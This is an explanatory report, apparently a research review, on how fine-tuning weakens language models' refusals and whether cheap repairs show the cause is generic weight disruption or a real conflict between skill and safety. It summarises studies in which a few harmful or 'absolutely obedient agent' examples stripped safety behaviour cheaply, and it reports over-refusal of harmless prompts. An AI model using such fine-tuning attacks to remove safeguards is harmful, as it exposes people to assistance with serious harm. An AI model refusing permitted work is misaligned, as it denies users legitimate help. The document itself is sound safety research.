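# Cheap restoration of safety after fine-tuning as evidence about its cause

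## Fine-tuning, refusals and two explanations of safety loss

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on a smaller dataset, usually to teach it a task such as solving school mathematics or answering a company's customers. Before this stage, developers have trained most chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Fine-tuning often weakens this tendency to refuse, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. A few safety examples (training pairs of a harmful request and a refusal or other safe answer), or a constraint on the model's weights, can often restore the refusals while the new skill appears to remain. The ease of this repair might help explain why fine-tuning made the model less safe.

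Repair here means any step that restores safety after fine-tuning has weakened it, while prevention happens before or during fine-tuning. The two are easy to confuse because both can use the same safety examples. A developer can mix these examples into the task data to preserve safety, or train the model on them afterwards to restore it.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. This produces knowledge and fluency but no reliable habit of declining anything. Developers add the habit afterwards, usually with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. In the supervised stage each prompt comes with a target answer, and training raises the probability that the model gives to that target. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective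 as a weighted sum:

$$L = \alpha \sum \ell(x_h, y_r; \theta) + (1-\alpha) \sum \ell(x_b, y_a; \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The first sum runs over harmful requests $x_h$ paired with refusals $y_r$, the second over harmless requests $x_b$ paired with helpful answers $y_a$, and $\ell$ is large when the model gives the target a low probability. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much refusing counts relative to helping. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which relies on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, making about 5% of the training pairs refusals is often enough for the model to answer some 95% of toxic prompts safely. Since a model can learn to refuse from so few examples, it is a little less surprising that little training is needed to restore refusal after it is lost.

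In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring model rewards them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed what it rewards. OpenAI's o3 model had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on the request's apparent intent. For GPT-5, the reward became $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ scores the answer's helpfulness and $s$ its safety, each between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however useful it is, and a bare refusal gets little.

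### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Suppose a user now fine-tunes such a model on $m$ examples, each with a system prompt $s_i$ (the developer's standing instructions), a user message $u_i$ and a desired answer $a_i$. Training looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights that makes the desired answers likely:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i; \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

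*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula, which scores the model only on the fine-tuning examples. If all the examples concern cookery, any change that makes the cookery answers more likely counts as an improvement, regardless of how it affects the answer about explosives.

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. A cheaper and very common alternative is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction, so that the layer computes with

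$$W + AB^T$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $A$ is $d \times r$ and $B$ is $k \times r$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. (Hu and colleagues write the product as $BA$; the form $AB^T$ follows *Safe LoRA* (2024), a repair method.) A $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, the two factors together have 65,536, or 1/256 as many. One factor starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the file that stores a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and the model performed tasks about as well as it did with full fine-tuning.

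Two features of LoRA matter for safety. The correction can change a layer's output only within $r$ directions, which limits what fine-tuning can disturb. The correction also stays separate from $W$ until someone merges them, so a developer can inspect, edit or remove it.

### How researchers score safety

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. For a test set $H$,

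$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{1}[\text{the judge labels the answer to } x \text{ unsafe}]$$

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this version in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, with another language model as the judge. Xue and colleagues instead search the answer for stock refusal phrases and count the attack as successful if they find none. The two methods can disagree, for example on a rambling, unhelpful answer that contains no refusal phrase. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that differences in the judge, the prompts or the number of tries per prompt often make it impossible to compare ASRs from different studies. They also point out that most such studies equate safety with refusal, which is open to question.

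A before-and-after difference within one study is more reliable, but still noisy. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned the same small Llama model on the same data several times, changing only the random seed. After four epochs (passes through the data), the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

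Qi and colleagues used a finer scale. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). They report the average score and a harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that got a 5. The rate is similar to a strict ASR, since a half-hearted answer graded 3 does not count.

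None of these numbers show whether a model refuses everything. Checking for that requires a test of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, especially ones that resemble harmful requests. The standard test is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about killing a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Llama-2-70b-chat with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. *OR-Bench* (2024) extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) finds that over-refusal persists on harmless questions that sound risky, such as "Where can I shoot a good photo?"

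A low attack success rate (ASR) can be misleading on its own. Xue and colleagues trained an "uncensored" Llama 3 model to refuse harmful requests, using the general-purpose instruction dataset Alpaca as the harmless half of the data. ASR on three harmful benchmarks fell from between 80% and 86% to below 1.4%, but the model also refused 95.75% of the questions in a set of school mathematics problems.

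### The observation of 2023

Systematic study of this kind of safety loss largely began with Qi and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on three kinds of data. The first was openly harmful, pairing requests with harmful answers. The second was ten hand-written conversations that contained nothing toxic but trained the model to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and to open each answer with a promise to comply. The third was ordinary instruction data, from Alpaca and a similar set called Dolly. The table gives the harmfulness rate before and after fine-tuning.

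| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Training on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service cost less than 20 cents, and training Llama on them took five weight updates.

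The results in the first three rows are alarming but fairly easy to explain, since the data in effect taught the model to comply with anything. The last two rows are harder to explain, and their results have held up on newer models. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples, and ASR rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, ASR was 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000, so LoRA delayed the loss more than it stopped it. Full fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0, so the training damaged more than safety, although safety fell much further.

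### Generic disruption and conflict

Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations for the benign cases, without choosing between them: catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of earlier learning under new training, and a built-in tension between being helpful and being harmless. This report considers slightly more general versions of both.

The generic disruption explanation is that safety fell because training moved the weights, regardless of what skill the model was learning. The damage should then depend on how far and how abruptly the weights moved, and hardly at all on the subject of the training data. Harmless datasets on different subjects should reduce safety by similar amounts when they move the weights by similar amounts. Other abilities that the new data do not exercise should also suffer. Some other setting of the weights, perhaps close by, should give the model both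 the new skill and the refusals.

According to the conflict explanation, safety fell because the new skill is hard to combine with safe behaviour. If so, some skills should damage safety far more than others, gentle training should not help much once the model has actually learned the task, and any method that restores refusals should also remove part of what the model learned.

The early evidence fits the first explanation somewhat better but doesn't settle much. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches, which make updates larger and less steady, generally led to more harm from the same Alpaca data. But Alpaca is an awkward test case, and arithmetic would be a cleaner one. Alpaca's requests always get an answer, so the skill it teaches is arguably compliance, which should interfere with refusing if the conflict explanation is right.

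Fraser and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the data's content from the effect of the training process. They kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the datasets' answers with the model's own, then fine-tuned as before. Safety fell only slightly. They conclude that new content causes more of the damage than the mechanics of fine-tuning. This result may not be evidence against generic disruption, though. A model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them presumably changes the weights very little, in which case both explanations predict little harm.

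Guo and colleagues ran a more direct test using gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the weights alters the training loss fastest. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of openly harmful examples, then trained on the 100 that resembled them least. ASR still reached 52.7%, against 76.2% for 100 random examples. With a second ranking method it reached 66.7%, and on the model that had received the most extra safety training, the least similar examples produced a higher ASR than random ones (70.6% against 63.4%). They conclude that clashing gradients can worsen the loss of safety but aren't necessary for it.

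That is good evidence about gradients but weaker evidence about conflict, because a gradient describes only the next small step from one setting of the weights. Two goals can call for opposite changes to the weights at that setting and still both be met at another.

### What counts as a trade-off

Whether a model can be both skilled and safe depends on which combinations of skill and safety are achievable with a given starting model, budget and set of permitted methods. A trade-off exists where, among the best achievable combinations, more of one requires less of the other. Economists call these best combinations the Pareto frontier.

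In an invented example, skill is the percentage of test problems solved, safety is the percentage of harmful requests refused, and the edge includes the (skill, safety) pairs (84, 80), (80, 95) and (76, 99). Ordinary fine-tuning produces a model at (80, 40), well inside the edge. A good repair can move it to (80, 95), gaining 55 points of safety without losing skill. Raising safety another four points, to 99, lowers skill by four points. The trade-off therefore appears only once the model reaches the edge. Under the conflict explanation, fine-tuning moved the model along the edge, while under generic disruption it moved the model inside.

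A model trained to refuse can have room to improve in both safety and helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of one model that differed only in the style of safety training. The version rewarded for safe and helpful answers was safer on ambiguous requests than the version trained to refuse, about as safe on malicious ones, and more helpful on both. Part of the helpfulness gain depends on the scale used, which gives a flat refusal the lowest mark and rewards a safe alternative.

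Researchers can observe only the best results of the methods tried so far, not the edge itself. Xue and colleagues replaced some 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 harmless requests that they had built from the harmful ones. Refusals of school mathematics dropped from 95.75% to 0.99%, while ASR rose by between two and seven points. Most of the apparent trade-off between safety and usefulness therefore came from a poor choice of data, though a small trade-off remained. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusal on three models, and none combined robust refusal, undiminished capability and easy correction. This could be because the edge rules out that combination, or because of a limit of those three methods.

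### Why the cause matters

The cause of safety loss matters to anyone who sells fine-tuned models, and it also bears on a dispute about whether capabilities or alignment generalize further. Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that capabilities do, so an AI system that becomes competent far outside its training will not reliably keep its good behaviour. His reason is that many kinds of training teach systems to think accurately, whereas nothing comparable pulls their goals towards the ones people intended. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, traces the claim to Eliezer Yudkowsky as well and sets it beside the opposite view, that alignment generalizes further. When fine-tuning on harmless data removes a model's refusals, it looks like a small version of what Soares fears. The resemblance is worrying if the cause is a conflict between the fine-tuning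 and safety, but mostly superficial if the cause is crude changes to the weights. A successful repair would probably not change Soares's mind much. He had already written that current models' good answers to moral questions are weak evidence either way, and that he expects systems to do better on various alignment measures before the jump in capability that worries him.

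## The view that safety loss is a side effect of retraining

The case for generic disruption rests on evidence from repair. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on mathematics, and the model begins to answer harmful requests. If skill at mathematics had itself displaced the refusals, restoring them should reduce that skill. Yet several repairs reportedly restore safety with almost no loss of skill. Some need only a single safety example, and Bach (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, reports fewer harmful responses after repair with usefulness maintained or even improved. So the loss of safety was probably a side effect of learning the skill rather than a requirement for it.

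The argument works as an existence proof. If the repaired model solves as many problems as it did before the repair, and refuses as it did before fine-tuning, then at least one setting of the weights produces both results. This conclusion requires no theory of how training works. Larger conclusions from the same repair are harder to support.

### Three conclusions from one repair

The most modest conclusion is that the safety loss was avoidable for this skill, at this level, in this model. One repaired model is enough to establish this, provided the tests of skill and safety are good.

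A stronger conclusion is that generic disruption caused the loss. The repaired model is weaker evidence for this, because it shows where training could have ended but gives little information about how the fine-tuned model became unsafe. If the fine-tuning data consisted of thousands of customers' questions, all answered, the easiest way for the model to fit them might be to become more willing to answer anything, which would weaken its refusals. A few safety examples could then teach it to refuse harmful requests without making it worse at customer service, even though the content of the data, and not the mere movement of the weights, had caused the problem.

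An easy repair gives the least support to the boldest conclusion, that capability and alignment do not trade off in general. A model well inside the Pareto frontier can gain safety without losing capability, whatever the frontier looks like. Refusing plainly harmful requests is also only a small part of what people mean by alignment. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, hold that gaining capability through fine-tuning "inevitably compromises safety". A repair that restored safety and kept the gained capability would be a counterexample, but one counterexample doesn't show that trade-offs are rare.

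### Safety loss as catastrophic forgetting

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-developed version of the side-effect view, which treats safety loss as catastrophic forgetting, with safety training as the old task and the user's data as the new one. If this is right, standard remedies for forgetting should also preserve safety. Alssum and colleagues report that they do, and that the best of them also maintain task performance. They make an exception for harmful fine-tuning data, which contradicts the safety training.

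Two tasks don't have to be incompatible for a model to forget one while learning the other. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, proved this in a setting simple enough to follow exactly. They assume that a single set of weights fits every task perfectly, then train on one task at a time. Each round of training moves the weights $w$ to the nearest point that solves the current task, with inputs $X_t$ and correct answers $y_t$:

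$$w_t = \arg\min_w \|w - w_{t-1}\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad X_t w = y_t$$

An invented model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows the effect. The old task requires $a = 1$ and the new one requires $a + b = 0$, so $(1, -1)$ solves both. Training on the old task moves the weights from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$. Training on the new task then moves them to the nearest point where $a + b = 0$, which is $(0.5, -0.5)$. The model now does the new task perfectly but has lost half of what it learned for the old one.

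How much the model forgets depends on the angles between the two tasks' inputs. Evron and colleagues show that a pair of tasks is guaranteed to cause no forgetting, whatever the correct answers are, only if every angle is 0 or 90 degrees. After one pass through both tasks, intermediate angles cause the most forgetting, and the example above uses the worst one, 45 degrees. Over a long enough sequence of tasks, forgetting can be almost total, even though one set of weights would solve them all.

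In the regression model, the loss is always avoidable, but its size depends on the new task. So even if safety loss is avoidable forgetting, it does not follow that the disruption is generic, in the strict sense that the subject of the training hardly matters.

The same example also shows that a repair can damage the new skill even when the two tasks are compatible, simply because it doesn't practise that skill. Retraining on the old task alone moves the weights from $(0.5, -0.5)$ to $(1, -0.5)$, which restores the old task and spoils the new one. Alternating between the tasks halves the error each round and approaches $(1, -1)$, which solves both. Language models are far more complicated than this, but the same logic applies. A repair that loses little of the new skill is good evidence that two goals are compatible, but a larger loss may only reflect a poor repair method.

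### How far a cheap repair should shift belief

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much a cheap repair says about the cause. Let $D$ be generic disruption, $C$ conflict, and $E$ the observation that a repair restored safety at no visible cost to the skill. If $D$ and $C$ are the only candidates, then

$$P(D \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(E \mid D)\,P(D) + P(E \mid C)\,P(C)}$$

As an illustration, if disruption and conflict start out equally likely, and an easy repair has probability 0.9 under disruption and 0.2 under conflict, then observing an easy repair raises the probability of disruption from 0.5 to $0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10)$, or about 0.82.

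The figure of 0.2 is largely a guess about how often the tests would miss harm from a repair. If conflict is real, a repair should make the model worse at something, and it will look harmless mainly when the tests miss that loss. If the tests would have missed most losses, so that the figure is 0.7, the probability of disruption rises only to $0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35)$, or about 0.56, and the same observation is almost no evidence rather than fairly strong evidence.

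Tests do miss losses of this kind. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two models on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, mixing 500 safety-related examples into each stage. On Mistral-7B, training directly on those examples brought ASR an average of 51.1 points below the original model's, but it also raised over-refusal by 53.4 points on a hard set of harmless prompts. A milder version, which also trained the model to match the original's output scores, kept task scores about the same but still raised over-refusal by an amount that varied with the model and the test. Someone who looked only at ASR and task scores would have concluded that the added safety had no downside. The study tested prevention rather than repair, and over-refusal is a loss of general usefulness rather than of coding ability, but a repair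 could cause the same loss without those measures detecting it.

Noise in safety scores could also make an incomplete repair look complete. Fraser and colleagues found that these scores varied surprisingly after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

Even many successful repairs add little to the first if the studies use the same kinds of benchmark, because they probably miss the same losses of skill. Under the first set of numbers, two easy repairs would raise the probability of disruption to about 0.95, but only if they were independent. A better test of skill would be more informative than another successful repair judged by the existing benchmarks.

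The calculation also treats conflict as all or nothing. A weak conflict might lower accuracy by only half a point, which few studies could detect. If refusal depends on a small mechanism that is easy to switch on and off, easy repair is likely whatever caused the loss, which again brings the two probabilities closer.

### Changing the training instead of repairing the model

Repair is very ambiguous evidence about why safety was lost, so the side-effect view needs other evidence. One approach is to keep the training data fixed and change only how the model learns from it. If learning the data really conflicted with staying safe, gentler training should do little to prevent the loss, so finding that it preserves safety would support the side-effect view.

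Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, did this with Llama-2-7B-Chat and several smaller models. They varied the learning rate (the size of each update), the batch size, and the number of batches that contribute to each update. When gentler settings slowed learning, they trained for more epochs. They measured ASR on 520 harmful prompts by searching the answers for refusal phrases. They measured general performance with MT-Bench, in which another model grades answers to varied instructions on a scale of 1 to 10.

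They also tried keeping a running average of the weights, with the update

$$\theta_{\text{avg},t} = \eta\,\theta_{\text{avg},t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

where $\theta_t$ is the current set of weights and $\eta$ sets how much of the previous average survives each step. None of these changes used any safety examples. The table gives ASR for the Llama-2 model, with the MT-Bench score in brackets; the last row uses the "absolutely obedient agent" conversations from Qi and colleagues.

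| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary settings | Best tuned settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15.96% (4.46) | 4.62% (4.89) | 2.70% (4.33) |
| Alpaca | 18.46% (4.98) | 8.08% (4.67) | 3.08% (5.38) |
| Obedient agent | 45.77% (3.03) | 0% (3.03) | 0% (4.62) |

On Dolly, better settings removed about 70% of the unsafe answers and averaging removed over 80%, with little change in MT-Bench scores. Tuned settings also lowered ASR on plain harmful requests for two other models fine-tuned on Dolly, from 63.46% to 13.27% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.04% to 18.27% for Phi-3. The content of Dolly seems unlikely to require a loss of safety, because most of the loss disappears when a model is trained on the same data in smaller or steadier steps.

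The reason averaging works is less clear. Kim and colleagues say it retains safety knowledge from the original model. But at $\eta = 0.25$, the setting used for the Dolly result, the formula cuts the original weights' direct share of the average to a quarter of its previous value at every step, leaving less than a millionth after ten steps. Something else must account for most of the effect. Raising $\eta$ to 0.4 brought ASR to zero but lowered the MT-Bench score to 3.29, which looks more like a trade-off between safety and performance.

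Another sign of a tradeoff is that all three models scored between five and nine points lower on complex harmless prompts with the tuned settings than after ordinary fine-tuning. The tuned settings also gave much weaker protection against WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. The tuned Qwen model still gave unsafe answers to 66.7% of them, down from 83.1%.

The largest gap in the study is its measure of skill. MT-Bench tests general instruction-following, which these chat models already had, so a steady score doesn't show that the gentler runs taught the model anything new. The scores are also rough. Ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly gets 3.88 in one of the paper's tables and 4.46 in another, with the same ASR. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy on seven specific tasks with three models. Raising the learning rate tenfold did much more damage to safety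 but also gave higher accuracy on most of the tasks. Gentler runs may therefore preserve safety partly because the model learns less. However, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that safety generally fell in the first two epochs and then improved while task accuracy kept rising, which doesn't fit a steady trade-off between the two.

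Kim and colleagues also report two results that fit badly with the idea that only how far the weights move matters. First, ASR was 0% after fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, but 15.96% after fine-tuning on a similar amount of Dolly. ORCA resembled safety data slightly more than Dolly did, but Kim and colleagues consider the similarity far too low to explain the difference. Unless ORCA moved the weights much less, its content must matter. Second, a penalty on large changes to the weights barely helped on Dolly, where ASR was 14.42%, and did not help on Alpaca, though the penalty may have been too weak.

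### Moving the weights without teaching a skill

Kim and colleagues tested disruption more directly by adding increasing amounts of random noise to a model's weights. They found that safety disappeared while general performance was still declining slowly. The model learns no skill from noise, so a conflict between safety and a new skill can't explain this loss. The result also helps explain why fine-tuning can remove refusals from a model that otherwise seems to work normally.

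Very small changes do less harm. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) describes a "safety basin" in popular open models, a region around the original weights in which random changes leave safety intact. Fine-tuning damages safety by moving the weights out of this region. The two results are compatible if safety changes little inside the basin and drops sharply at its edge.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights less randomly than adding noise does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B while it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. They defined "danger" directions as the weight changes from training on harmful answers, and a "safety" direction as the change from further safety training. The weights drifted steadily along the danger directions and hardly at all along the safety direction. During the early, fast drift,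 the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 even as the drift slowed, roughly as one would expect if the model were leaving a basin.

A model has billions of weights, so purely random movement would have almost no component along a direction chosen in advance. The drift therefore counts against the simplest version of generic disruption, though it could still be a side effect that a different training run would avoid. Part of the drift may also come from how Wang and colleagues built the directions. They used supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of training as the Dolly run, for the danger directions, but trained on preferences between answers for the safety direction. Any two supervised runs might move the weights in partly the same way, whatever their data.

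### Teaching the same skill another way

If a skill conflicts with safety, the conflict should appear however the model learns the skill. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards only verifiably correct answers in mathematics or code. The reinforcement learning also penalises the model for moving away from its original output probabilities. Across the comparisons, supervised fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by about three.

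Results vary around the average. In the cleanest comparison, where all the models started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and were trained on mathematics, reinforcement learning did some damage to safety, but much less than supervised training. The original model gave harmful answers to 9.9% of 1,000 harmful prompts, the reinforcement-learning version to 15.7%, and two supervised versions to 27.5% and 50.3%.

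Cho and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. Suppose that each possible line of reasoning $r$ has a probability $g(r)$ of reaching a correct answer and a probability $s(r)$ of being safe. The best policy under their objective multiplies the original probability of each line by $w(r) = \exp(g(r)/\beta)$, then rescales, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for straying. The change in average safety satisfies

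$$|\Delta s| \le \frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s, w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

with the covariance and the mean taken over the original model's answers. Safety changes only to the extent that success and safety go together, or pull apart, among answers the model could already give. This is a useful way to state what conflict would mean. But the theorem concerns the probabilities of answers to a given prompt, and leaves out how training on one prompt alters the answers to others through the weights they share. That interference is exactly what generic disruption is about, so the support for the side-effect view has to come from the experiments.

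Those experiments don't completely isolate the effect of the training method. The supervised models also learned from different data, and Cho and colleagues describe the reasoning gains from their own reinforcement learning as modest at best. A fairer test would train both kinds of model to the same accuracy in mathematics and then compare their safety.

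## The view that capability and safety really compete

The opposing view is that a model has to give up some capability to gain safety, and vice versa. Chen and colleagues offer the fullest theory of this kind for fine-tuning, though the general idea is several years older.

### The alignment tax

Researchers usually use "alignment tax" or "safety tax" to mean whatever developers give up to make an AI system safe. A topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site, lists a 2017 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky on added development time among the early sources. Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, described the tax as what is lost by insisting on AI systems aligned with human values, and discussed ways to reduce it. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides it into lost performance, the effort of alignment work, and delay before release. A repair that takes little effort and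 computing has a low tax of the second kind, but a trade-off between capability and safety concerns only the first.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) includes an early measurement of how alignment affects capability. The researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each test problem. On two Python coding tests, this prompt made small models worse but improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, it slightly reduced accuracy at every size, though trivial formatting details affected accuracy much more. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might reduce capability more. Safety training has since lowered the reasoning accuracy of some models.

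*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea further back, to image classifiers that lost accuracy when researchers trained them to resist deliberately misleading pictures. The survey defines the safety tax as "inevitably" happening, which assumes the point in dispute. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) finds the evidence for language models mixed, and avoids the word "tax" partly because it suggests that paying guarantees alignment.

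The usual way of measuring the tax doesn't settle whether it is necessary. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a drop in a general test score $\Phi$ between the weights before and after safety training:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

A poor training method can cause a large drop in capability that a better one would avoid. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the capability lost when a stated method brings a model to a fixed safety target. This makes methods comparable, but the conflict explanation is correct only if even the best possible method must lose some capability.

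### Fine-tuning with a penalty on safety loss

Chen and colleagues analyse two common ways of protecting safety during fine-tuning. In the first, the user trains on the task and adds a penalty when the model does badly on safety data. The original safety data are often secret, so the user substitutes a public dataset. Write $\mu_f$ for the desired answers to the task prompts, and $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ and $\hat\mu$ for the prompts and answers in the substitute safety data. Let $\ell_f(\theta)$ be the model's average loss on the task data, where the loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired answer, and let $\hat\ell(\theta)$ be the same average on the substitute safety data. Training then solves

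$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta) + \lambda\, \hat\ell(\theta)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily safety counts. Chen and colleagues measure the outcome with two gaps. The capability gap $G_f$ is the model's average loss on the task minus the lowest achievable loss, and the safety gap $G_s$ is the same difference on the original safety data ($\mathcal{D}_s$, $\mu_s$). Zero is perfect in both cases.

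Theorem 1 limits the safety gap:

$$G_s = O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\right) + O\!\left(\|\hat{\mathcal{D}}-\mathcal{D}_s\|_{TV}\right) + O\!\left(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_s}\|\mu_s-\hat\mu\|_{TV}\right) + O\!\left(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_s} D_{KL}(\mu_s|\hat\mu)\right)$$

The first term shrinks as the penalty grows. The other terms measure how far the substitute data differ from the original data in their prompts and, in two ways, in their answers. A heavier penalty can't remove these terms, because it only makes the model fit the substitute data more closely.

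Theorem 2 limits the capability gap:

$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{both datasets}} \hat{\mathcal{D}}(x)\, D_{KL}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

The sum includes only prompts that can occur in both the task data and the safety data. Each term is the prompt's frequency in the safety data times the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which measures how much the safe answers differ from the task answers to that prompt. The limit rises when safety gets more weight, when more prompts are shared, and when the answers differ more.

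The proof compares the trained model with an imaginary hybrid, which gives the task answer to every task prompt and the safe answer to every other prompt. The hybrid is perfect at the task and falls short on safety data only at the shared prompts, by exactly the amount in the sum. Since training finds the lowest total loss, the trained model's total can't exceed the hybrid's, so the trained model's shortfall on the task is at most $\lambda$ times that amount.

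### A case with one shared prompt

Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$, and a single prompt appears in both datasets. It makes up a tenth of the safety data, and the two sets of answers to it diverge by 2 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). Then

$$G_f \le 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 0.1 \text{ nats}$$

A gap of 0.1 nats means that the model gives correct task answers about 10% less probability, in geometric mean, than the best possible model would. If the datasets share no prompts, the sum has no terms, so the limit is zero.

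The capability gap can be much smaller than the limit in Theorem 2. Suppose the safety data always pair the shared prompt with a refusal, while the task data do so 13.5% of the time, which gives the divergence of 2 nats. Suppose also that the prompt makes up a tenth of the task data. If the model can set its answer to this prompt independently of its answers to other prompts, the best solution is to refuse it about 42% of the time. The capability gap is then roughly 0.02 nats, a fifth of the limit.

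### Fine-tuning close to the aligned weights

The second strategy needs no safety data. The user starts from the aligned weights $\theta_s$ and forbids training to move further than a distance $\epsilon$ from them:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\theta-\theta_s\| \le \epsilon$$

Theorem 3 states that

$$G_s(P_\theta) \le G_s(P_{\theta_s}) + L_s\,\epsilon$$

where $L_s$ is the steepest rate at which safety loss can change within the permitted region. A model that has moved only a little, over gentle terrain, can't have become much less safe.

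For capability, let $g$ be the gradient of the task loss at the aligned weights and $L'_f$ a limit on how quickly that gradient changes. Theorem 4 is

$$G_f(P_\theta) \le G_f(P_{\theta_s}) - \frac{\|g\|^2}{2L'_f}$$

so the model is certain to improve at the task by at least the last term. The proof gets this improvement from one downhill step of length $\|g\|/L'_f$, which has to fit inside the permitted region, a condition that the theorem leaves out. When the region is smaller than that, the same argument guarantees an improvement of only $\epsilon\|g\| - L'_f\epsilon^2/2$.

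With this correction, the theorems do describe a tension between the guarantees for task loss and safety loss. Suppose, for illustration, that $\|g\| = 2$, $L'_f = 10$ and $L_s = 1$. A radius of 0.05 guarantees that the task loss falls by at least 0.0875 nats and that the safety loss rises by at most 0.05. A radius of 0.2 guarantees a fall of at least 0.2 but allows a rise of up to 0.2. The actual outcomes may be better than these guarantees. $L_s$ covers the worst direction in which the weights could move, so if the task requires movement only in directions that hardly affect refusals, safety can stay where it was at either radius.

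### The experiments with Llama-2-7B

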